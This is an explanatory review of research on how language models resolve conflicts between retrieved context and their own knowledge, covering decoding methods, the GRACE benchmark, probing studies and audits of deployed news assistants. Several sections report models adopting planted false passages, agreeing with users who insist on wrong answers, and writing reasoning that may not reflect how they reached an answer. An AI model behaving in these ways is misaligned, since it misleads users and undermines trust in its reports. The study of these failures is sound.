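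CAD, short for context-aware decoding, is a form of contrastive decoding. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the highest-scoring token is the most probable. CAD calculates the scores twice, with and without the context, and combines them:

Combined score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The weight α sets how strongly the method amplifies the changes the context makes. In a hypothetical example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and an altered passage gives "Taiwan" as the answer but also mentions France. With α = 1, the scores might be as follows:

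| Next word | Score with context | Score without context | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Taiwan | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| France | 1.4 | −0.5 | 3.3 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "Germany", the remembered answer. CAD avoids "Germany" but chooses "France", because the passage raised the score of "France" the most. The formula favors any word that the passage made more likely, even if the passage doesn't give it as the answer. This could explain some of the extra incorrect-match errors, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the errors more generally to methods that suppress a model's prior knowledge without comparing it with the passage.

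CAD may mostly have replaced one wrong answer with another, since over-confidence errors fell by 5.7 points while incorrect-match errors rose by 5.4. KRE must have turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because total errors rose by 7.5 points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered SQuAD passages from 95.2% to 81.4%. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, KRE made the model refuse so often that errors outside the two main types reached 49.3%.

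ChatQA-2.0, a version of Llama trained for RAG, showed the opposite pattern, with more over-confidence errors (23.3%) and fewer incorrect-match errors (2.0%) than the unmodified model. The results for ChatQA-2.0 and COIECD are less certain than the rest because their error breakdowns each add up to 35.0%, while the paper's accuracy scores imply totals of 24.6% and 28.2%, respectively.

FaithfulRAG uses the model's prior knowledge to search the passage. The model first lists the knowledge needed to answer the question, writes a short background text from memory, and extracts individual facts from it. Software then finds the five pieces of the passage most similar to those facts. The model tries to answer from these pieces, judges whether they are sufficient, and returns to the full passage if they are not. On SQuAD, FaithfulRAG roughly halved total errors and reduced both main types, over-confidence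 and incorrect-match errors. On MuSiQue, over-confidence errors fell from 13.6% to 7.4%, but incorrect-match errors rose slightly, from 5.2% to 6.0%.

So reducing one error does not have to increase the other. But all of these passages were false, and the method's 86.3% accuracy on SQuAD means the model gave the planted answer to 86.3% of the questions. Most of those answers would be wrong if judged against the facts.

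### A benchmark that changes only the context

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested true and false contexts for the same questions and scored the answers against the facts. Their benchmark, GRACE, draws its contexts from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as links, such as "Richard Dawkins – doctoral adviser – Nikolaas Tinbergen". Each question comes with four versions of the relevant facts, which the table shows for a question about Dawkins's adviser.

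| Context state | What the supplied facts contain |
|---|---|
| Clean | The link to Tinbergen |
| Broken | No link to an adviser |
| Wrong | A link to someone else in place of Tinbergen |
| Competing | The link to Tinbergen and the false link |

The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four states, so any difference between them comes from the context. Most results cover 675 questions, or 2,700 combinations of question and context.

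The benchmark's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, so it should answer only when *q* is above one half. Without context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right on 43.4% of the questions and wrong on 44.6%, a score of −1.2.

The next table shows Qwen's scores with different methods. The plain reader is a single prompt that lets the model use both the context and its own knowledge. Astute RAG is an existing method that starts from the model's own knowledge. The last row is Pham Van and Tran's system.

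| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong | Competing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| FaithfulRAG | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 | 21.2 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| New system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

FaithfulRAG scored slightly higher than the plain reader with clean facts and 10 points lower with wrong ones. Astute RAG avoided most of the drop in score from wrong facts but lost about 30 points with clean ones. The three methods' overall scores are within two points of each other, so they hide almost all of this difference.

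### Why a fixed rule scores along a straight line

These overall scores also depend on how often each state occurs. Pham Van and Tran consider a set of cases in which a share *f* of the contexts is right and the rest are wrong. If a method always treats the same input in the same way, its average score is

S(f) = f × (score on right contexts) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong contexts)

A model's average score changes linearly with *f*, the share of contexts that are right. If a context-follower scores +70 on right contexts and −60 on wrong ones, its average is 70*f* − 60(1 − *f*), or 130*f* − 60. A closed-book model scores −1.2 whatever the contexts contain. The two averages are equal when 130*f* − 60 = −1.2, which gives *f* ≈ 0.45, so the context-follower does better only when more than about 45% of contexts are right. It scores 57 when 90% are right and −27.5 when 25% are.

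Someone who knew the share could choose the better method each time. Their best score would follow the flat line up to 45% and the rising line after that, forming a curve that bends upwards. (With this scoring, always declining would score zero, slightly better than the closed-book model.) Pham Van and Tran prove that, in general, the best score achievable by someone who knows the share is a convex curve, and that no fixed method can rise above it at any point.

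The proof of Proposition 2 establishes only that a fixed method's line is straight, not that the method must do poorly at one end. A method that could recognise most false contexts from their content might score 70 on right contexts and 50 on wrong ones, and its line would still be straight. Pham Van and Tran write that no method in their tests did well on both "as Proposition 2 predicts", but this trade-off is an experimental finding about the methods they ran.

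At least one team reports a method that helps models both use context when they lack an answer and resist context that is misleading. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on called TCR that gives the model three signals, which estimate how closely the context relates to the question, whether the context is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer from memory. Compared with ordinary prompting, TCR raised the rate at which models recovered answers they lacked by 21.4 points and cut the rate at which misleading context overrode their knowledge by 29.3 points.

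On GRACE, however, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 17.0 overall with TCR, compared with 27.5 for the plain reader. With wrong facts, the scores were −41.5 and −19.1. This is only weak evidence against the original result. No trained version of TCR was available, so Pham Van and Tran retrained it, fixed three faults in its code, and wrote training data with Qwen instead of GPT-4o, which the original team had used. GRACE also supplies lists of linked facts, while Ye and colleagues mostly tested on ordinary passages.

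### Why the size of a disagreement does not show which source is right

A method might adjust to each question by measuring how much the context changes the model's predictions. AdaCAD, an adaptive version of CAD, does this by setting α at every step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without context. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, this is

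JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The result ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69 for predictions that give probability to entirely different outcomes.

Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the divergence. In the earlier question about Tesla's illness in 1873, suppose a model gives "malaria" a 90% probability and "cholera", the right answer, 10%, and a correct passage reverses these figures. The divergence is about 0.37. It is the same if another model starts with 90% on "cholera" and a false passage moves it to 90% on "malaria". AdaCAD would amplify the passage's influence equally in both cases, helping the first model and harming the second.

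Working out which source is right takes other information. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the context is right rather than the model = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from how often each source is right when they conflict. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed evidence is if the context is right than if the model is right. A measurement that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Large disagreements could still be more common when one particular source is wrong, even though the formula is symmetric, so Pham Van and Tran checked on GRACE whether the measurement is equally probable in both cases.

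AdaCAD's weight at the first token of Llama's answers was higher when the context contained wrong facts than when it was clean (0.335 against 0.284), so the divergence that sets the weight is a weak signal of a false context. Among the wrong contexts, the weight averaged 0.345 on questions that the model had answered correctly without context and 0.343 on those it had answered incorrectly. AdaCAD therefore amplified the false context just as strongly when the model's own answer was right. A more direct test of whether the weight depends on which source is right would compare false contexts that contradict a right answer with true contexts that correct a wrong one.

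The damage is clearest on the 267 questions that Llama had answered correctly without context. These were the results when the prompt contained wrong facts.

| Outcome | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% | 16.5% |
| Declined | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% | 51.3% |
| Right | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 32.2% |

With false contexts, the plain reader also lost most of the model's right answers, but usually by declining to answer, while AdaCAD mostly gave wrong answers. On the same questions with true contexts, AdaCAD was right 92.8% of the time and the plain reader 81.1%, but AdaCAD's rate of wrong answers with false contexts was about 50 points higher. The plain reader's tendency to decline doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen with the same prompt gave wrong answers to 72.4% of the questions it knew.

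Amplification may not account for the whole increase from 19.9% to 69.7%. The plain reader's prompt includes an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" when neither source supports an answer, while CAD and AdaCAD ran with AdaCAD's prompt. AdaCAD also made more errors than CAD even though its weight is always below CAD's fixed value of 1, so errors do not simply increase with amplification. Running AdaCAD's prompt with α set to zero would show how much of the increase came from the prompt.

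There is some evidence in the AdaCAD results. When Pham Van and Tran divided the wrong contexts into thirds by the weight at the first token, AdaCAD's score fell from −38.2 in the lowest third to −79.1 in the highest, while the plain reader's score showed no clear trend across the same thirds. But the pattern disappeared when they used the average weight over all the tokens in an answer instead.

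### A system that takes reliability as an input

Pham Van and Tran's system is designed to supply both the evidence and the prior odds. In six separate runs, a language model writes notes from its prior knowledge about the question and the supplied facts. A small trained model estimates the chance that each note is true, partly from how many runs produced it. The language model then reads the notes and the unedited context and reports what each source supports. Finally, a trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and gives no answer if no probability exceeds 50%.

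The user tells the selector what share of contexts to expect to be right, written π. The selector learned from data in which this share was 25%, so it adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 / 0.75]

For example, if an answer from the context has a 40% chance of being right, it would normally be too uncertain to give. If the user expects 75% of contexts to be right, the formula multiplies the answer's odds by nine, which raises its chance of being right to about 86%, and the system can give it.

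When the team set π to the true share of right contexts, the system matched or beat the best existing method at every mixture tested. With Qwen, it led by 25.7 points when 10% of contexts were right, 21.3 points at 50% and 11.4 points at 75%. At 99%, the lead shrank to 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, because following the context is already nearly optimal there. Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, Qwen's overall score fell from 45.3 to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's.

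The adjustment is exact only under an assumption called label shift. The share of right contexts may change from one setting to another, but right contexts must otherwise look the same everywhere, and so must wrong ones. GRACE meets this condition because each mixture uses the same questions and the same altered facts. A real search system might not, since its errors could be outdated pages one month and deliberate fakes the next, and a selector trained on outdated pages might misjudge fakes.

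The user also has to estimate π, and a bad estimate can remove the protection. With π at 0.99, Qwen scored −63.7 on wrong contexts, almost the same as the plain reader. Smaller errors matter less, since the overall score across all four GRACE states changed by less than two points as π moved between 0.1 and 0.5.

The false facts in GRACE are sometimes easy to spot. In 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, the false answer was George Washington, and one of these contexts named him as a child of the musician Fela Kuti. With Qwen, the system scored about the same on these cases as on the others, so it doesn't seem to have relied on the repeated name. The team got these results on the same data it used to develop the system, and describes them as an upper bound on performance elsewhere.

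The results on other question sets were mixed:

- On Housing Statute QA, a set of yes/no legal questions, the closed-book model was wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0 with Qwen, below the plain reader's 11.4.
- On GRACE-QT, which has other types of question and unaltered contexts, the model again had little useful knowledge. The system scored 2.7 and the plain reader 4.0, a difference within the margin of error.
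- On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents were false, the system beat the plain reader by 11.1 points with Llama. But a method that ignored the document and declined 62% of the questions scored almost 20 points higher than the system.

The selector was also overconfident on *ClashEval*, giving Llama's answers an average 49% chance of being right when only 18% were. An earlier version had failed on two other question sets because it treated any name in a note as a possible answer. It once answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. Both problems suggest that developers would have to retrain the selector for new kinds of question, using examples with known answers.

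### Whether the model had the right answer

When a model gives a false answer from its context, it may have lacked the correct answer, or had it and followed the context anyway. Better use of prior knowledge can help only in the second case. Comparing the model's answer with its closed-book answer, given without the context, provides a first indication of which case applies. Some researchers have looked for more direct evidence inside the model.

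A common method is probing. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict something about the case from these activations. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) probed Llama3-8B just before it produced the first token of its answer. Their probe predicted with about 90% accuracy whether the context contradicted the model's closed-book answer. Accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers and peaked around the 14th of the model's 32 layers.

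A second probe predicted whether the model would follow the context or keep its own answer, and performed best around the 16th layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. The order of the peaks fits this account but does not prove it, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The main results come from passages with swapped names, so the first probe may have partly detected that a name did not fit the surrounding text. Zhao and colleagues did not use either probe to compare questions that the model could answer without the passage with questions that it could not, and separating the two causes requires that comparison.

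*That's Deprecated!* tested whether such a signal carries over from one kind of task to another. The team trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then applied them to programming tasks in which the prompt said that a Python function or operator no longer existed. In most layers, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It reached 80.65% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but that was the best result from many layers. The probes worked much better on the kind of task they were trained on, so most of what they detected was probably specific to that task.

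The same team then changed the model's activations with a method called steering. They calculated how the activations typically changed when a prompt contained a conflict, kept the part of that change that the probe responded to, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations as the model generated a new answer. They tested this on programming tasks with the 8B model, using a probe trained on the factual questions. When the model had not already used the intended source, steering moved the answer to that source in 12.6% of cases. It succeeded in 25.0% of attempts to move the answer towards prior knowledge and 9.2% of attempts to move it towards the context.

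Intervening on a model's activations and observing how its answer changes provides causal evidence that a probe can't. Here the effect was small, so the direction the probe found had at most limited control over which source the model used. The team also says it had not yet tried more advanced causal tests.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports much larger effects from intervening on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Earlier researchers had divided the influential heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and switched off one group to favour the other. Li and colleagues found that the same head could act as both. In the small model Gemma-2B, switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer given in the context by 0.13 when a single sentence supported that answer, but lowered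 it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

Interventions that helped separately could also cancel each other out. With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. This is probably because changing an early head also changes the input to later heads.

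The team's method, JuICE, therefore runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of heads that had a consistent effect across different kinds of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of facts, such as capitals and book authors.

| Model and method | No conflict | False sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
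| Gemma-2B, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2B, told to use its own memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2B, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

When given a coherent false paragraph, the unmodified models almost never answered correctly. After the intervention, they answered correctly about as often as they did with no conflict. The information must still have been available inside them, so in most of these errors the model had the right answer but followed the context. This is the strongest evidence considered here for that explanation, though it comes from small models without assistant training and from simple facts. It also shows that the attention heads targeted by the intervention can change the answer, but not how an unmodified model chooses one.

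Li and colleagues also used JuICE in the opposite direction, to make models rely more on the context. This raised the rate at which Gemma-2B gave the context's answer from 45.0% to 66.2% on a different group of tests. JuICE doesn't determine which source is more reliable, so someone has to choose the direction beforehand, and the method has the same problem on GRACE as any other fixed rule.

Researchers usually can't inspect the activations of commercial models, but they can ask a model to write out the answer that the context implies and then its own answer. Chen and colleagues did this in May 2026 with a method called Context-Driven Decomposition. The model compares the two answers and, if they conflict, identifies the claim responsible, checks it against established facts and gives a final answer. On 2,250 questions with altered contexts, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy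 from 63.0% to 78.1%. Just telling the model to override any context that contradicts established facts raised it to 73.5%, so most of the gain didn't require the separate steps.

The team then tested whether the written comparison affected the final answer. They inserted a mistake into it or cut it short, and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

Sensitivity = (accuracy with the original text − accuracy with the damaged text) / accuracy with the original text

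Gemini's final answers were highly sensitive to damage to the text it had written, which is evidence that they depended on that text. Three Claude models also became more accurate with the method, by 2.2 to 4.6 points, but damaging the text affected their answers much less. For those models, the written comparison may not describe how they reached the answer, so a developer can't rely on it to diagnose the cause of an error.

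Even for Gemini, the method does not reliably establish the model's prior knowledge. The model writes "its own" answer with the context already in the prompt, so a false context may influence that answer too. Asking the question in a separate prompt without the context avoids this, but a closed-book answer can also miss knowledge that the model has. In one part of GRACE, Pham Van and Tran took questions that the model had answered wrongly without context and gave it the facts with one link removed. In 37.8% of these cases, the model still wrote the missing link in its notes.

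## Errors observed in deployed systems

Testers chose the text in the prompt in the experiments, but in a product a search program chooses it, from pages that change from day to day. Outsiders usually see only the answer and its citations. Evidence from products therefore shows which errors reach users, but rarely why the model made them.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google's AI-written search answers included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to two retrieved pages, a forum thread containing a joke and a satirical article. They write that the model "knew better", but they don't show how it answers without the retrieved pages.

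A model is unlikely to suggest glue as an ingredient on its own, so the page probably caused the error. To classify the error as adopted false context, we would also have to know that the model gives sound advice without the page. It probably does for pizza, since training text contains plenty of ordinary cooking advice. This is less clear for the rocks, because asking how many rocks to eat implies that some number is right, and a model might accept that premise without reading any page.

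The classification also depends on the task. If Google had told the model to summarise the search results, the model did so faithfully, and the fault lay in the search or the instruction. We also can't judge from this case how common such errors are, because people shared these answers for being absurd. A wrong date or a slightly wrong dose would not have spread as widely.

### How often real searches return conflicting pages

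The 25% figure that Liu and Roth cite for unambiguous questions comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which puts it at "as much as 25%". Under that paper's definition, a person or model answers a question from each page separately, and the question counts as conflicting if any two answers differ.

This definition is deliberately looser than logical contradiction, and a single page that leads to a different answer is enough to meet it. Suppose a search returns ten pages, and each has an independent 3% chance of leading to a different answer from the rest. About 26% of questions would then count as conflicting, even though 97% of the pages agree. *ConflictScore* repeats the 25% figure as a rate of "contradictory evidence", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

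Some papers report higher rates of conflict. Cattan and colleagues used deliberately difficult queries and labelled 65% of them as conflicting, but the share is 40% without those whose results merely complemented each other. Pham Van and Tran give 57% of web queries, citing a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues on conflicting web references. People who build a benchmark about conflicts have good reason to collect queries that produce them, so neither benchmark gives a safe estimate for ordinary searches.

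The best available figure for plain factual questions is "up to a quarter". It leaves out subjective questions, on which real users probably encounter more disagreement.

### The European audit of news assistants

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of these assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

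| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing issues include claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no source. They are the main reason Gemini did worse than the other assistants. All four assistants had similar accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led them to poorly matching pages and increased the number of sourcing issues.

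The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's samples, which had 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. The BBC had also moved from mostly paid versions to free ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in the models.

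### Opposite errors under one label

A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the faults into 38 "failure modes". One is out-of-date information, which the main report describes as among the most common accuracy problems.

In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A source that ChatGPT cited had the right answer. Copilot told Canada's CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately reported a CBC article from 2023, but the article was out of date because Sweden joined in 2024.

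The pope answer looks like ignored evidence, and the NATO answer looks like adopted false context, or a shared error if the model's prior knowledge was equally old. Using one label for both makes sense for a newsroom, since both readers got outdated news, but a developer can't tell from that label whether the model should rely more or less on its sources.

Even ChatGPT's error about the pope can't be classified with certainty, because its search may have passed on only part of the page, or the product may have attached the citation after the model wrote the sentence. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot the same question, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. The answer contained the relevant fact, but the model failed to conclude that Francis was no longer pope.

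Other cases resemble errors from the experiments more closely. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact, much as Google's search had done with the glue joke a year earlier. Perplexity said that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, although he had spent four of those years as prime minister. The evaluator suspected that Perplexity had used a source that gave his total time in power as 25 years. If so, it misread the passage, the kind of error that *FaithfulRAG* calls an incorrect match.

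Documents also conflicted with each other, mostly old and new reports of the same event. Yle's reviewers found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into a misleading account. Of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", 47% had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

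### Later audits

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found the same weakness. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules or figures as current, and some presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If the second error came from an accurate page about another place, it is what Wang and colleagues call out-of-scope evidence.

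In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

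In this test, the user's question contains the false claim, so the chatbot's search can return pages that refute it. This makes the task easier than when the only source is a single false page. The test can't show whether the gap between chatbots and summaries comes from the model, the search or the instructions.

### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) compared commercial legal research tools, which search legal databases, with GPT-4 without such a search. The study used just over 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was between 17% and 33% for the commercial tools and 43% for GPT-4.

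The lower rates don't show that specialised models handle conflicts better. The tools could search a legal library and GPT-4 could not, so search alone could explain the difference, whereas the controlled comparisons of medical models gave both models the same documents. The hallucination label also covers both errors about the law and wrong citations.

### Search agents that start from a wrong answer

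In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested models in a setting closer to real use, but controlled the evidence by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They tested open models, not commercial products, on 830 multi-step questions. They first recorded each model's wrong closed-book answers. They then put a wrong answer back into the conversation, either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as a claim by the user, and measured whether the model corrected it.

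In the first part, the models could not search. They received passages containing the right answer after an earlier reply had confidently stated the wrong one. Every closed-book answer was wrong, so repeating it counted as ignoring the evidence, and the rates are conditional on that initial error. Gemma 4 repeated the wrong answer in 0.6% of cases, Qwen3.5 in 2.1%, gpt-oss-120b in 3.0% and Nemotron 3 Nano in 27.5%.

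When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's rate rose to 49.1%. The accuracy of gpt-oss also fell, from 94.9% without any earlier answer to 82.4%, but for a different reason. Of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without this pressure, it declined to answer 34, which at least gave the user no false confirmation, and agreed with the user on 19.

In the second part, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches. The table covers 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, so the percentages are rough. In the "wrong answer" columns, the conversation included the model's earlier wrong answer, presented as a hesitant guess.

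| Measure | Nemotron, no earlier answer | Nemotron, wrong answer | Qwen3.5, no earlier answer | Qwen3.5, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right page appeared in the agent's own search results | 42% | 31% | 44% | 44% |
| Agent opened a decisive source | 19% | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Agent opened one when the right page was listed first | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% |
| Correct when the decisive passage was already in the prompt | 12 of 26 | 9 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

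When the agents searched on their own, they mostly failed before they saw the evidence. The right page was missing from the results in more than half of the runs, and the agents often didn't open it when it was there. Even when it was at the top of the first results, they opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. In a related test, showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of right pages found by 8.6 points, but it raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

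Qwen3.5 nearly always answered correctly when the decisive passage was in the prompt from the start. Nemotron failed at a later step, and in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer. Given the same passages and no search tool, it had answered correctly 89% of the time, so it could use the evidence but often kept searching instead. The scoring program also rejected answers in bold type, which accounted for a small part of Nemotron's deficit. Accepting them would have raised the two Nemotron counts in the last row to 14 and 11.

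In a larger set of runs on 100 questions, Nemotron repeated its earlier wrong answer on 21. The logs show that its searches had not returned the right page in any of those cases, but someone who saw only the conversations might conclude that it had ignored what it found.

### What an outside auditor can recognise

An auditor who has the assistant's response and knows the facts can tell whether the assistant answered incorrectly or declined to answer. The table lists what else the auditor needs to assign each label.

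| Error | What the auditor also needs |
|---|---|
| Claim credited to the wrong source | The cited page |
| Unreported disagreement | The retrieved documents |
| Adopted false context | The retrieved documents and the closed-book answer |
| Ignored evidence | The retrieved documents and the closed-book answer |
| Disrupted answer | The retrieved documents and the closed-book answer |
| Order flip | A second run with the same documents in another order |

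An assistant may read a page and not cite it, so its citations can't fully substitute for the retrieved documents. This matters most when an answer fails to report a disagreement, because the uncited page is the one whose claim was left out. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore gives its judge model the question, the answer and the retrieved documents before asking whether the agent identified or missed a conflict. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, checked the documents behind 100 answers and found several answers that matched the reference even though the retrieved text contradicted itself. An audit of the answers alone would have passed all of them, though the test was small and used a platform sold by González and Díaz's own company.

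Auditors can sometimes infer the closed-book answer from dates. Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, and the models behind the assistants had almost certainly finished training before then. A correct answer that month must therefore have come from a retrieved page, since the answer from training alone would have been "Francis". Questions about recent changes give auditors a rough test for ignored evidence if they can establish that a current page reached the model. The approach doesn't work for adopted false context, because that error requires the model to have already learned the correct fact.

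Outsiders can't test deployed systems for order flips because they can't rearrange the documents. Repeating a question daily, as Full Fact did, can show that an answer is unstable, but a change from one day to the next may come from new search results, an updated model or randomness in how the model chooses words.

### Agreement with the experiments

Three of the four models in Pagadala and colleagues' test ignored evidence at low rates, consistent with the 4% to 7% in *ClashEval*. A recent model can still do far worse, as Nemotron did, at least when its wrong answer is already in the conversation.

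Models appear to adopt false claims from the supplied context much less often in audits of deployed systems than in laboratory experiments, where they followed a lone false passage in most cases. The results are compatible because outright falsehoods are rare near the top of real search results. Outdated pages are more common there, but few of the experiments use them.

Products also decline to answer far less often than models do in many experiments. The European assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, while Gemma 4, in the search-agent study, declined 58% of the time when its passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. If products seldom decline when their search has failed, some of their errors will be guesses on questions that the same model would have declined under an experiment's prompt.
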